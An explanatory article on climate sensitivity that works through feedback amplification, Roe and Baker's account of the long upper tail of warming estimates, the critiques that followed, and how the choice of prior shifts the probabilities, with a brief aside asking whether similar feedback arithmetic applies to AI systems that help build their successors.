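# Feedback amplification and uncertainty about catastrophe: climate sensitivity and advanced AI

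## What is climate sensitivity, and what does feedback do to it?

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere doubles and then stays doubled. Climate scientists commonly use it to compare models, past climates and projections of future warming. For more than thirty years, the published range was roughly 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and a great deal of research barely narrowed it. One proposed explanation is based on the arithmetic of feedback, which would apply to any system whose response adds to its own cause.

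The usual definition refers to "eventual" warming because the oceans take up heat slowly, and the surface needs centuries to reach its final temperature. The definition also excludes some effects of warming, as Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Extra CO2 that warming releases from soils or oceans does not count, because the definition fixes the concentration in advance. The retreat of the great ice sheets, which can take thousands of years, does not count either. Climate sensitivity is therefore not a forecast for any particular date, which would also require a guess about emissions and an estimate of how fast the oceans absorb heat.

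### Forcing and the first 1.2°C

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at an average of about 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 100 of that, and the planet absorbs the rest and emits it as infrared radiation. In a steady climate, the energy going out matches the energy coming in. CO2 absorbs some of the infrared on its way out, so if its concentration doubles, the outflow drops and the Earth gains about 3.9 watts per square metre more than it loses. This initial imbalance, before the surface warms, is called the radiative forcing.

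The Earth then heats up, and a warmer body radiates more. Climate scientists call this the Planck response, and Forster and colleagues put it at 3.22 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. If nothing else changed, the imbalance of 3.93 watts per square metre would close after about 1.2°C of warming (3.93/3.22). Few climate scientists dispute this figure. A cruder calculation in 1979, which treated the Earth as an ideal radiator, gave 1°C.

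Other things do change, though. A feedback is any process that warming sets off and that alters the energy balance in turn. A positive feedback adds to the warming and a negative one reduces it. These are the main ones:

- **Water vapour:** warmer air carries more moisture, which is itself a strong greenhouse gas.
- **Lapse rate** (the rate at which air cools with height): in the tropics the upper air warms more than the surface and so radiates more heat to space, which cancels part of the water vapour effect.
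- **Surface ice:** snow and sea ice melt and uncover darker land and water, which absorb more sunlight.
- **Clouds:** they reflect sunlight but also trap infrared, so their feedback depends on which clouds warming adds or removes, and at what height.

Researchers usually count water vapour and lapse rate as one feedback, because climate models with a large value for one tend to have a large offsetting value for the other.

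### Feedback as a series

Suppose the feedbacks together return half of any warming as further warming. The first 1.2°C then brings another 0.6°C, the 0.6°C brings 0.3°C, the 0.3°C brings 0.15°C, and the total creeps up towards 2.4°C and goes no higher. The fraction returned in each round is the feedback factor, f. For any f between 0 and 1 the sum is

1.2 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = 1.2 / (1 − f).

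A shorter derivation gives the same formula. The total warming T is the first 1.2°C plus a fraction f of T itself, so T = 1.2 + fT, and solving for T gives 1.2/(1 − f). The rounds are only a method of calculation. In the atmosphere all the processes run at once, and only the total has physical meaning.

The multiplier 1/(1 − f) is the gain, the factor by which feedback enlarges the response.

| Feedback factor f | Gain | Warming for doubled CO2 |
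|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2°C |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4°C |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 3.4°C |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.0°C |

A given increase in f adds more warming when f is already high. Raising f from 0 to 0.5 adds 1.2°C, while raising it from 0.65 to 0.8, a step less than a third as large, adds 2.6°C. At the threshold, f = 1, each round of feedback adds as much warming as the one before, so the sum has no limit and the formula breaks down. The formula also describes damping, when f is negative, so an f of −0.5 would hold the warming to 0.8°C.

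When several positive feedbacks act together, their feedback factors add, but the extra warming is greater than the sum of what each would cause alone, because each feedback also amplifies the warming that the others produce. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) cites climate-model estimates of 0.31 for water vapour and lapse rate combined, 0.09 for surface ice and 0.22 for clouds. Acting alone, the first would add about 0.5°C to the basic 1.2°C, the second 0.1°C and the third 0.3°C, for a total of roughly 1°C. Acting together, they have an f of 0.62 and add almost 2°C. Nobody can therefore say how many degrees the cloud feedback adds without first specifying how strong the other feedbacks are.

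Climate papers do not all define feedback terms the same way. Roe and Baker take their terms from electronics, where engineers first worked out the theory of feedback amplifiers. Many other climate papers follow a 1984 convention that swaps the meanings of "feedback factor" and "gain".

### The feedback parameter

Even more often, climate scientists skip f and use the feedback parameter, which is the change in the Earth's net energy balance per degree of warming, in watts per square metre per degree. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, compare it to the stiffness of a spring. The forcing is the pull, the warming is the stretch, and a stiffer spring stretches less. In a stable climate the total parameter is negative, because warming must increase the net loss of energy to close the imbalance. Some authors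 drop the minus sign. The warming needed to close the imbalance is the forcing divided by the size of the parameter.

Dividing each feedback by the Planck response of 3.22 gives its f. The Planck response is how much more heat the planet radiates to space per degree of warming when there are no feedbacks. The central estimates of Forster and colleagues give the following values.

| Process | Feedback parameter (W/m² per °C) | Feedback factor f |
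|---|---|---|
| Planck response | −3.22 | (reference) |
| Water vapour with lapse rate | +1.30 | 0.40 |
| Surface ice and snow | +0.35 | 0.11 |
| Clouds | +0.42 | 0.13 |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.16 | 0.64 |

The total f is 1 − 1.16/3.22, or 0.64, and the gain is 2.8. Dividing the forcing of 3.93 by 1.16 gives a warming of 3.4°C, as does multiplying the 1.2°C of warming without feedbacks by the gain. The feedbacks offset nearly two thirds of the original 3.22, and the remaining 1.16 is a small difference between larger numbers, each with its own error.

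### Likely ranges and fat tails

Describing such errors requires a few terms from probability, which a commute can illustrate. Someone drives to work every day and records how long it takes. Over the years, a plot of how often each time occurs approaches a curve that peaks around 30 minutes and falls on both sides. When the curve is scaled so that the total area under it is 1, it is a probability density, and the area under it over any range of minutes is the chance that a journey falls in that range. If two journeys in three take between 25 and 40 minutes, that range is "likely" in the IPCC's sense, which requires a probability of at least 66% and so leaves up to about a one-in-three chance that a journey falls outside it.

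The curve is lopsided because no journey takes only two minutes, while a crash or a snowstorm can delay the driver for hours. The long stretch on the right is the upper tail, and the chance of a very long journey depends on how fast it thins out. Suppose one journey in 10 takes more than 45 minutes and one in 40 takes more than 90. If the tail is exponential, every further 45 minutes divides the chance by four again, so one journey in 640 takes more than three hours and about one in 160,000 takes more than six. A fat tail falls off as a power of the time, so in this example every doubling of the time divides the chance by four. One journey in 160 then takes more than three hours, and one in 640 takes more than six. A year of records would hardly be enough to distinguish the two cases, yet a journey of more than six hours is about 250 times as probable with the fat tail.

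For climate sensitivity, the six-hour journey is a warming of 6 or 8°C from a single doubling of CO2.

### The range that hardly moved

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how reliable early predictions of warming were. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for five days in July. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues), estimated the warming from doubled CO2 to be "near 3°C with a probable error of ±1.5°C".

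The estimate drew on five three-dimensional simulations, three from Syukuro Manabe's group at Princeton and two from James Hansen's at NASA. Only one of the five had been published. The simulated warmings ranged from about 2°C to 3.9°C. Charney and colleagues judged that Manabe's models probably understated the feedbacks from ice and from high-level moisture and cloud, and that Hansen's overstated them. So they took 2°C from Manabe's group as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two runs, as an upper bound. They then added a margin of 0.5°C at the bottom and 1°C at the top, the larger one to account for high clouds, which gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. They described their bounds as "at best informed guesses" and attached no probability to the range.

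Twenty-eight years later, the IPCC's *Equilibrium and Transient Climate Sensitivity* (2007) gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and a most likely value of about 3°C, and identified clouds as the main reason models disagreed. In its 2013 summary for policymakers, the IPCC moved the lower end back to 1.5°C, which restored the range given at Woods Hole thirty-four years earlier. The upper end had stayed at 4.5°C throughout. The IPCC gave no best estimate in 2013 because the lines of evidence did not agree on one, and it judged values above 6°C "very unlikely", meaning a chance of less than one in ten.

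Scientists had learned something by 2013. The range now came with a stated probability of at least two in three, which made it a stronger claim than a range with no probability, and the evidence behind it included a much longer temperature record as well as models. Still, computing power, observations and the number of scientists working on the problem had all grown enormously, and one would expect that growth to have narrowed the range.

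Roe and Baker proposed a simpler explanation in 2007 than the usual ones. Because f is already well above zero, the formula 1/(1 − f) turns even a modest error in the feedbacks into a wide range of warming with a long upper tail. The usual explanations were that scientists understood the individual processes too poorly, especially clouds, that the processes interact in ways too complicated to follow, or that the climate is chaotic. In the old range, a sensitivity of 1.5°C corresponds to an f of 0.2, 3°C to 0.6, and 4.5°C to 0.73. The lower half of the range therefore covers three times as much of f as the upper half, so near the top even a small disagreement about feedbacks leads to widely different estimates of warming.

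On the day the paper appeared, the climate scientists' blog RealClimate warned that to read it as proof that sensitivity is unknowable "would be quite wrong", and in 2020 Sherwood and colleagues did publish a narrower range. The range may have gone so long without narrowing because measurements were poor, which better data could fix, or because of a property of the climate system itself. If it was a property of the system, other systems with feedback may share it. AI systems that help to build their successors would also form a feedback loop, and an error in an AI system's goals might grow in a similar way. It is an open question whether the same arithmetic applies to those risks and gives them the same long upper tail.

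## How does a modest error in the feedbacks become a long upper tail?

Roe and Baker's 2007 argument combines the formula 1.2/(1 − f) for the warming with an estimate of f and its error. They express the error as a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the central estimate and about 95% within two. They say the spread in f can come from poor understanding of the physical processes, imprecise observations, or variation in the strength of the feedbacks themselves. Research can reduce the first two, but if the feedbacks vary greatly, f has no single value to measure.

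### The error grows with the square of the gain

Suppose the true f is larger than the estimate by a small amount e. The gain is then 1/(1 − f − e) instead of 1/(1 − f), and subtracting the second fraction from the first gives

increase in gain = e × (old gain) × (new gain).

When e is very small, the two gains are almost equal, so the error in the gain is roughly the gain squared times the error in f. At a gain of 3, which means a warming of 3.6°C, an error of 0.01 in f changes the gain by about 0.09. With no feedback, the gain is 1, and the same error changes it by only 0.01.

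The exact version matters for larger errors because the new gain is bigger than the old one if f is higher than expected and smaller if f is lower. Roe and Baker's worked example uses a central f of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of the spread among climate models.

| Position in the estimate of f | f | Warming for doubled CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below | 0.39 | 2.0°C |
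| One below | 0.52 | 2.5°C |
| Centre | 0.65 | 3.4°C |
| One above | 0.78 | 5.5°C |
| Two above | 0.91 | 13.3°C |

Lowering f by 0.13 from its central value reduces the warming by 0.9°C, while raising it by the same amount adds 2.0°C. A second step down removes only another half a degree, but a second step up adds almost another 8°C. If the central f were zero, the warming would be easy to predict, because the same error of 0.13 would put it between 1.1 and 1.4°C.

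The squared gain was known before Roe and Baker's 2007 paper. A later review, *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009), credits it to several earlier works, including the Charney report and *Climate Sensitivity* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1984), the paper that swapped the names of gain and feedback factor. Hansen and colleagues noted that where feedback is already strong, a moderate addition can greatly increase climate sensitivity. When Roe and Baker's paper came out, RealClimate said that the 1984 paper and a 1988 paper by Michael Schlesinger had shown essentially the same result, and called the new paper probably the most succinct and accessible treatment so far.

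### From a bell curve to a lopsided one

Roe and Baker went further than the error formula and derived the whole probability curve for the warming. This means converting the bell curve for f into a curve for degrees, and the conversion rests on a simple fact. "f lies between 0.6 and 0.7" and "the warming lies between 3 and 4°C" describe the same event, so they must have the same probability. The degree between 8 and 9°C corresponds to a much thinner strip of f, from 0.85 to 0.867, and so receives much less probability. In general, one degree of warming near a value T covers a strip of f about 1.2/T² wide. Multiplying the height of the bell curve at the matching f by this width gives the probability density of the warming:

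h(T) = (1.2/T²) × 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp[−(1 − f̄ − 1.2/T)² / (2σ²)]

Here f̄ is the central estimate of f, σ is the standard deviation of f, and 1 − 1.2/T is the value of f that produces a warming of T.

The long tail arises because equal strips of f cover wider ranges of warming as f approaches 1. In the worked example, values of f between 0.85 and 1 have a probability of about 6% and correspond to all warming above 8°C. The matching strip on the low side, from 0.30 to 0.45, has the same probability but covers only the half degree between 1.7 and 2.2°C. The warming curve peaks at 2.8°C, with half of the probability above 3.4°C, about a quarter above 4.5°C, and only 3% below 2°C. The halfway point stays at 3.4°C however large the error is, because half of the bell curve for f always lies above 0.65. A larger error moves the peak to a lower warming while raising the chance of extreme warming. With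 a σ of 0.2, the most likely warming would be 2.4°C.

How fat the tail is depends on the margin, the number of standard deviations between the central estimate and the threshold f = 1. In the example it is 0.35/0.13, or 2.7. At very high values of T, the term 1.2/T becomes negligible and the exponential settles at a constant that depends only on the margin. The constant is 0.027 for a margin of 2.7 and would be about 0.000004 for a margin of 5. Beyond that point only the factor 1.2/T² still shrinks, so the density falls to a quarter with each doubling of the warming, which makes the tail fat in the strict sense. But this happens only at many tens of degrees, where the formula no longer describes any real planet. Between 8 and 16°C the density falls about elevenfold, rather than fourfold.

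The bell curve also leaves a 0.4% chance that f is 1 or more. Roe and Baker treat such values as an unphysical runaway. Roe notes in the review that in a real system, some process the model leaves out would eventually stop the growth.

*This Climate Goes to Eleven (2007)*, a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, shows the same effect with a simulation. It uses 10,000 random draws of f from a bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest quarter of the draws spans 0.28 and the highest quarter 0.29, so the sample is close to symmetric. After conversion to gains, the lowest quarter runs from 1.3 to 2.1 and the highest from 3.0 to almost 26. The maximum comes from a single draw and would differ in another sample of 10,000, but the gains would be lopsided every time.

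### The speed of a car

Myles Allen and colleagues had already explained the long tail in a chapter of *Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change* (2006), which Roe and Baker cite. They describe two observers timing a car over 10 metres. The measured time is half a second, so the best estimate of the speed is 72 km/h. But each observer's reaction time has an error of about 0.2 seconds, so the true time could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97 seconds. The upper end of that range means the car was going at least about 36 km/h. The lower end gives no useful upper limit on the speed, because speed is inversely proportional to time, and when the time is short, a small difference in it corresponds to a large difference in speed. Cars at 500 km/h and 1,000 km/h differ by less than 0.04 seconds over the distance.

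Climate scientists are in a similar position. At high sensitivities, the quantities they can observe, such as how much extra energy the planet loses as it warms, are proportional to one divided by the sensitivity. Allen and colleagues collected seven estimates based on quite different data, including twentieth-century warming, the last ice age and the present-day climate. Plotted against sensitivity, all seven had long upper tails and looked very similar above 4°C. Plotted against the inverse of sensitivity, they were much closer to bell curves. Allen and colleagues concluded that even if the data made a sensitivity below 4°C likely, the upper limit would be 7°C at 90% confidence and somewhere above 10°C at 99%.

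Those figures assume that, before anyone looks at the data, every value of the sensitivity is equally probable. Statisticians call this starting assumption a prior. In their supplement, Roe and Baker point out that their own curve follows from a different prior, in which every value of f is equally probable. Starting from equal probabilities for every warming removes the factor 1/T² from the formula and makes the tail even fatter. Roe and Baker regard the factor as a consequence of the relation between f and warming, not an assumption they chose. Even so, two people with the same data and different priors would give different odds on a warming of 8°C.

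### Where the error in f comes from

Roe and Baker estimated the error from two comparisons of climate models, one by Robert Colman (2003) and one by Brian Soden and Isaac Held (2006). Each covered a different set of models, and the standard deviation shows how much the models in a set differ.

| Feedback | Colman: average f | Colman: standard deviation | Soden and Held: average f | Soden and Held: standard deviation |
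|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour with lapse rate | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Surface ice and snow | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Clouds | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

The averages add directly, but independent errors add as squares, so Colman's total error is the square root of 0.06² + 0.06² + 0.11², or 0.14. This total depends only on the size of each error, not on the strength of the feedback, so a small feedback that scientists know poorly can add as much uncertainty to the warming as a large one. In Colman's set, the ice feedback is about a quarter as strong as the water vapour feedback, but the models disagree about both by the same amount, so the two contribute equally.

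RealClimate took this to mean that clouds do not cause the tail, contrary to what many people assume. The claim is right about the shape of the curve, since a total error of 0.14 produces the same tail whatever its source. But clouds account for most of the total, with 63% of the squared error in Colman's models and 88% in Soden and Held's. If scientists knew the cloud feedback perfectly and nothing else changed, the error in f would fall to about 0.08 in the first set and 0.04 in the second.

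The spread among models is also only a proxy for the real error. A mistake that all the models share would not show up in the table, because it would not make their results differ.

The bell curve is also an assumption. In the 2009 review, Roe defends it with the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent errors tends towards a normal distribution whatever the individual errors look like. The theorem offers limited support here because there are only three terms and one of them dominates. In slides for a talk, Roe and Baker concede that the distribution of f cannot strictly be normal, but they argue that any reasonable shape would lead to much the same result.

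They also treat f as constant while the planet warms, but a hotter planet sheds heat more efficiently and its water vapour feedback weakens slightly. Roe and Baker estimated that these two effects together lower f by only 0.01 to 0.02, and that removing the lopsidedness would take changes about 25 times as large. They allowed that several stronger interactions between feedbacks might exist, which could add another 0.1 or so to the standard deviation and would be far harder to estimate than the feedbacks in the table.

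### Comparison with other estimates

If the formula is right, the feedbacks measured in one group of models should predict the spread of warming in another. Roe and Baker tested this against climateprediction.net, a project that ran a climate model on volunteers' home computers. Its researchers had produced about 5,700 versions of a single model by changing the settings for clouds and other processes, and published the resulting distribution of climate sensitivity. Roe and Baker put two sets of feedback values into their formula without adjustment, one from Colman and one from Soden and Held, and both of the resulting curves matched the published one quite well. They then looked for values that reproduced the position and height of its peak, and got a closer match with an f of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

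They fitted the formula in the same way to distributions from six other studies that used a wide variety of methods. The fits were good near the peak and less good in the tails. This is weaker evidence than the unadjusted comparison, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match most curves that have one peak and a long right-hand side. The fitted values also ranged widely, from 0.15 to 0.86 for f and from 0.10 to 0.35 for the error. One of the six studies had itself used an equation of the same form, as Roe and Baker mention in a note, so its agreement was guaranteed. Still, thousands of runs of a full climate model by climateprediction.net gave roughly the curve that simple addition of feedbacks predicts, which makes it hard to argue that chaos or some exotic interaction is needed to explain the long tail.

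### What a smaller error would change

Roe and Baker could use the formula to ask how much the range would narrow if scientists knew the feedbacks better. The table below applies the formula to a central f of 0.65 and counts cases with f of 1 or more as warming above 8°C.

| Standard deviation of f | Below 2°C | 2 to 4.5°C | 4.5 to 8°C | Above 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20% | 41% | 14% | 25% |
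| 0.20 | 11% | 56% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 5% | 66% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 79% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% |

The second column of percentages covers the likely range that the IPCC gave in 2007, and the third covers the band just above it, from 4.5 to 8°C. Roe and Baker found that the chance of a warming in that higher band is "very insensitive" to the error in f. As the error falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the chance rises from 14% to 20% and then falls to 18%. It changes so little because a smaller error moves probability from the extreme tail towards the centre, and some of it lands in this band, replacing what the band loses to the range below.

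In their supplement, Roe and Baker repeated the calculation with a bell curve cut off so that warming could not exceed 8°C, to check that the result did not depend on the far end of the curve. The chance of 5°C or more then barely changes with the error, staying between about 12% and 16% for errors between 0.10 and 0.30.

They concluded from this that foreseeable improvements in understanding and observation "will not yield large reductions in the envelope of climate sensitivity", and that the same insensitivity probably explained why three decades of work had made so little difference. Knutti and Hegerl reviewed the evidence and also judged that the physics of the response makes high values fundamentally difficult to exclude.

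The table supports a narrower claim than the one in Roe and Baker's abstract, which is that the probability of "large temperature increases" in general is relatively insensitive to better knowledge. The chance of more than 8°C drops from 25% to 2% as the error falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and Roe and Baker acknowledge this steady decline in the body of the paper. The chance of 4.5 to 8°C is less sensitive, but it too is down to 5% once the error reaches 0.05. The conclusion about research therefore depends on a judgement, which can't be derived from the formula, that scientists were unlikely to reduce the error from 0.13 or 0.14 to 0.05 any time soon.

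Roe and Baker predicted that the range in the next IPCC report would not differ greatly from the 2 to 4.5°C given in 2007. In 2013 the IPCC gave 1.5 to 4.5°C, which was consistent with their forecast, although anyone who assumed that a range unchanged for decades would stay the same could have made the same prediction. The range of 2.6 to 3.9°C that Sherwood and colleagues published in 2020, with a probability of 66%, is harder to reconcile with Roe and Baker's view. By the same formula, it corresponds to an f between about 0.54 and 0.69, and so to an error of roughly 0.08.

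## Would measuring the feedbacks better shrink the tail?

Better measurements of the feedbacks would shrink the tail, but its far end would shrink well before the part between 4.5 and 8°C. Roe and Baker were more pessimistic, and critics attacked their conclusion on several grounds. In this dispute, "fat tail" can refer either to the mathematics of unlimited warming or to amounts of warming that could actually happen.

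### The formal tail

The tail is formally fat if its density falls off as a power of the warming. This depends only on the probability curve for f at the threshold, f = 1. If the curve is above zero there, the density at a very high warming T is roughly the curve's height at f = 1 times 1.2/T². A bell curve is above zero everywhere, so the tail is fat in this sense however small the error in f.

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) point out in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* that such a distribution has no finite average. Each time T doubles, the chance of a warming between T and 2T halves but the warming doubles, so every doubling adds the same amount to the average, and the doublings never end. Ruling out f = 1 itself does not fully solve the problem. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2009) assumed that the probability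 curve for f falls in a straight line to zero at f = 1. The density of the warming then falls as 1/T³, which gives a finite average but still an infinite variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Weitzman also remarked that nobody had explained how to cut off a bell curve at f = 1 in practice, or even how to think about doing so.

No measurement with a bell-shaped error can remove this kind of infinity, but it comes from temperatures that no planet could reach. With Roe and Baker's error of 0.13, warmings between 100°C and 2 million °C add only about 1°C to the average. In *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, a later reply to critics, Roe and Baker (2011) recalled that they had also tried cutting off the tail at f = 0.85, which corresponds to 8°C, and that the formula still reproduced the published distributions very well.

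### The margin to the threshold

In the practical sense, a tail is fat if it leaves a worrying probability that warming will reach, say, 6 or 8°C. The size of the error in f matters a great deal here, because it determines how many standard deviations separate the central estimate of f from the threshold. If that number is m, the height of the bell curve at the threshold is proportional to exp(−m²/2) divided by the standard deviation.

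Halving Roe and Baker's error from 0.13 to 0.065 doubles the margin from 2.7 to 5.4. That quadruples the exponent and reduces the exponential from 0.027 to 0.0000005. The narrower curve is also twice as tall at its peak, so its height at the threshold falls about 26,000-fold. The tail still falls as 1/T², but it contains almost no probability.

The table below extends the earlier calculation from Roe and Baker's formula, again with a central f of 0.65. The "middle half" is the range of warming with a quarter of the probability below it and a quarter above it.

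| Standard deviation of f | Margin | 4.5 to 8°C | Above 8°C | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 14% | 25% | 6.0°C |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 18% | 16% | 3.1°C |
| 0.13 | 2.7 | 20% | 6% | 1.8°C |
| 0.10 | 3.5 | 18% | 2% | 1.4°C |
| 0.065 | 5.4 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.9°C |
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 5% | under 0.01% | 0.7°C |

The insensitivity that Roe and Baker found in 2007 is therefore real, but for this central estimate it ends at a margin of about 3.5.

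The margin also grows if the central estimate of f falls, so research that found the feedbacks weaker than expected would shrink the tail even if it left the error unchanged. In Roe and Baker's formula, with the error of 0.20 they used for the comparison, lowering the central f from 0.75 to 0.55 halves the chance of 4.5 to 8°C, from 22% to 11%. This does not fit their description of that chance as very insensitive to the central estimate as well as to the error.

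### Two ways of measuring spread

Hannart and colleagues accept that feedback amplifies errors. They object that Roe and Baker measured the uncertainty in f by its standard deviation, but the uncertainty in the warming by the probability that it falls in a fixed interval, 4.5 to 8°C.

The probability of falling within a fixed interval is a poor guide to the width of any distribution, whether or not feedback is involved. For a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of a value between 1 and 3 is 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5, 16% with 1, and 24% with 2. It falls back to 8% with a standard deviation of 10, because much of the probability has then spread past 3. Near its peak, the chance hardly changes with the spread. The errors that Roe and Baker considered lie around a similar peak for the interval from 4.5 to 8°C.

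When Hannart and colleagues measured both spreads in the same way, the insensitivity disappeared. For small errors, the spread of the warming is about 9.8 times the spread of f (1.2/0.35²), and for larger errors it grows faster than that. In the table, halving the error from 0.13 to 0.065 cuts the width of the middle half of the warming distribution from 1.8 to 0.9°C. Hannart and colleagues used the middle half for their own graphs because the formal tail makes the standard deviation of the warming infinite, one of the few practical problems the tail causes.

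They were right that Roe and Baker claim too much in their abstract, which refers to the "breadth" of the distribution. But someone planning sea walls may care less about breadth than about the chance of exceeding 4.5°C, which falls more slowly. Cutting the error from 0.20 to 0.10 more than halves the width of the middle 50% of the distribution, but lowers that chance only from 34% to 20%.

The benefit of further research also depends on how large the error already was. Hannart and colleagues put it at about 0.09, small enough that the chance of 4.5 to 8°C has begun to fall, instead of Roe and Baker's 0.13. The difference seems to come from how the errors are added up. Roe and Baker treated the errors in the separate feedbacks as independent. But Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, examined 12 climate model runs from the IPCC's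 2007 assessment and found that models with a stronger cloud feedback tended to have weaker feedbacks from ice and from water vapour and lapse rate. The models implied a 95% range of 2.1 to 5.5°C with this offsetting, and 1.9 to 8.0°C without it.

By the formula 1.2/(1 − f), those two ranges correspond to errors in f of about 0.09 and 0.12, so the offsetting could account for most of the disagreement. If the offsetting has a physical cause, the smaller error is the better one to use, and the chance of warming above 8°C is about 1%. If modellers have, knowingly or not, adjusted their models towards an expected answer, the smaller error understates the uncertainty, and a chance nearer 6% is a better estimate.

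### How lopsided the curve is

In *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, Roe and Armour (2011) responded to several critics and examined the lopsidedness of the curve instead of its width. They divided the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median, so a symmetric curve scores 1. With a central f of 0.65 and an error of 0.13, the three percentiles are 2.1, 3.4 and 8.6°C, and the score is 4.0. They calculated that lowering the score to 2 would require an error of 0.07, and that eliminating the lopsidedness would require an error about ten thousand times smaller than today's.

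For a bell curve in f, some algebra turns this score into a simple expression. If m is the margin, and one ignores the small chance that f is 1 or more, then

score = (m + 1.64) / (m − 1.64),

where 1.64 is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve to its 95th percentile. The central estimate and the error therefore affect the lopsidedness only through the margin. An error of 0.07 gives a margin of 5.0. Roe and Armour found that they could reach the same score of 2 by keeping the error at 0.13 and lowering the central f to 0.31, which gives a margin of 5.3.

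The score is exactly 1 only if the margin is infinite, so research can be worthwhile without making the curve completely symmetric. With an error of 0.01, the score would still be 1.1, but 90% of the probability would lie between 3.3 and 3.6°C, and the tail would no longer be a concern.

Roe and Armour found the same pattern in estimates that don't use separately modelled feedbacks. These estimates compare the observed warming, which they put at 0.76°C, with the forcing that caused it, after subtracting the heat still going into the ocean. They put this net forcing at 0.90 watts per square metre with a standard deviation of 0.55, so it is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero. If the true value were close to zero, a very small forcing would have caused all the observed warming, and the climate would be extremely sensitive. Zero net forcing is therefore the threshold in this method. The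 resulting percentiles are 1.5, 3.0 and 12.1°C, with a score of 6.0. The standard deviation of the net forcing would have to fall to 0.21 to bring the score down to 2.

Roe and Armour cite the agreement between the two kinds of estimate to argue that Hannart and colleagues "overreach" when they call Roe and Baker's result a mathematical artefact. This argument misses the complaint, because Hannart and colleagues used "artefact" for the flat stretch in the chance of 4.5 to 8°C, and they accept the amplification that produces the tail.

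Roe and Armour also call the total chance of exceeding 4.5°C "stubbornly persistent". In the formula, that chance falls from 39% at an error of 0.30 to 26% at 0.13 and 10% at 0.065, so their description fits the early reductions in error better than the later ones.

### The choice of prior

All these percentages also depend on the choice of prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior for each possible value by the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if that value were true.

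An imprecise measurement can be badly misleading without a sensible prior. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) gives the example of a man who drops a stone from head height while a colleague times the fall at 0.60 seconds, using a stopwatch with an error of 0.25 seconds. Someone who treats every fall time as equally probable beforehand must conclude that there is a 16% chance the man is less than 60 cm tall. Someone who starts from the known heights of adult men learns almost nothing from the stopwatch and still estimates his height at about 1.75 metres.

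Climate scientists have no sample of other Earths on which to base a prior. Many of them used a uniform prior on the warming, which treats every value up to some limit as equally probable, and thought it expressed ignorance. In an earlier paper, *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*, Annan and Hargreaves (2011) called the properties of this prior unacceptable. No prior can represent complete ignorance, because treating all values of one quantity as equally probable means strongly favouring some values of another.

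Suppose the warming lies between 0.37 and 10°C, the limits Annan and Hargreaves used in 2020. Before any measurements, a uniform prior on the warming gives a 52% chance that it exceeds 5°C. A uniform prior on the feedback parameter over the matching range gives only a 4% chance of that, and a 65% chance that the warming is below 1°C. A prior that is uniform in the feedback parameter is also uniform in f, because equal steps in one correspond to equal steps in the other. A uniform prior on warming therefore puts much more probability on values of f close to the threshold than a uniform prior on f does.

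Annan and Hargreaves show how much this matters with an estimate from satellite measurements. Year-to-year changes in the Earth's energy balance and temperature give a feedback parameter of 2.3 watts per square metre per degree (dropping the minus sign), with a standard deviation of 0.7. The same data lead to three different ranges.

| Prior | 5th to 95th percentile of warming |
|---|---|
| Uniform in the feedback parameter | 1.1 to 3.2°C |
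| Half-Cauchy (a long-tailed curve) | 1.2 to 5.2°C |
| Uniform in warming, up to 10°C | 1.2 to 6.9°C |

The half-Cauchy prior gives a 50% chance that the warming exceeds 5°C, and its density falls slowly above that, so it does not rule out high values in advance. It also keeps the same general shape when converted from warming to the feedback parameter. Annan and Hargreaves find these properties attractive but do not claim that everyone should adopt this prior.

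Another defect of the uniform prior on warming is that the answer depends on the upper limit chosen for warming. As warming grows, the likelihood levels off at a small constant instead of falling to zero, so every extra degree the prior allows adds probability to the tail. For Roe and Baker's f of 0.65 with an error of 0.13, a limit of 10°C gives a 12% chance of more than 8°C. Raising the limit to 20°C increases the chance to 32%, with no change in the data. Roe and Baker's own curve, which corresponds to a uniform prior on f, gives 6%.

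Better measurements would settle most of this argument. If the error were 0.065, the same three priors would give chances of about 0.5%, 0.7% and 0.1%. The prior's influence on the tail falls from large to very small as the margin grows.

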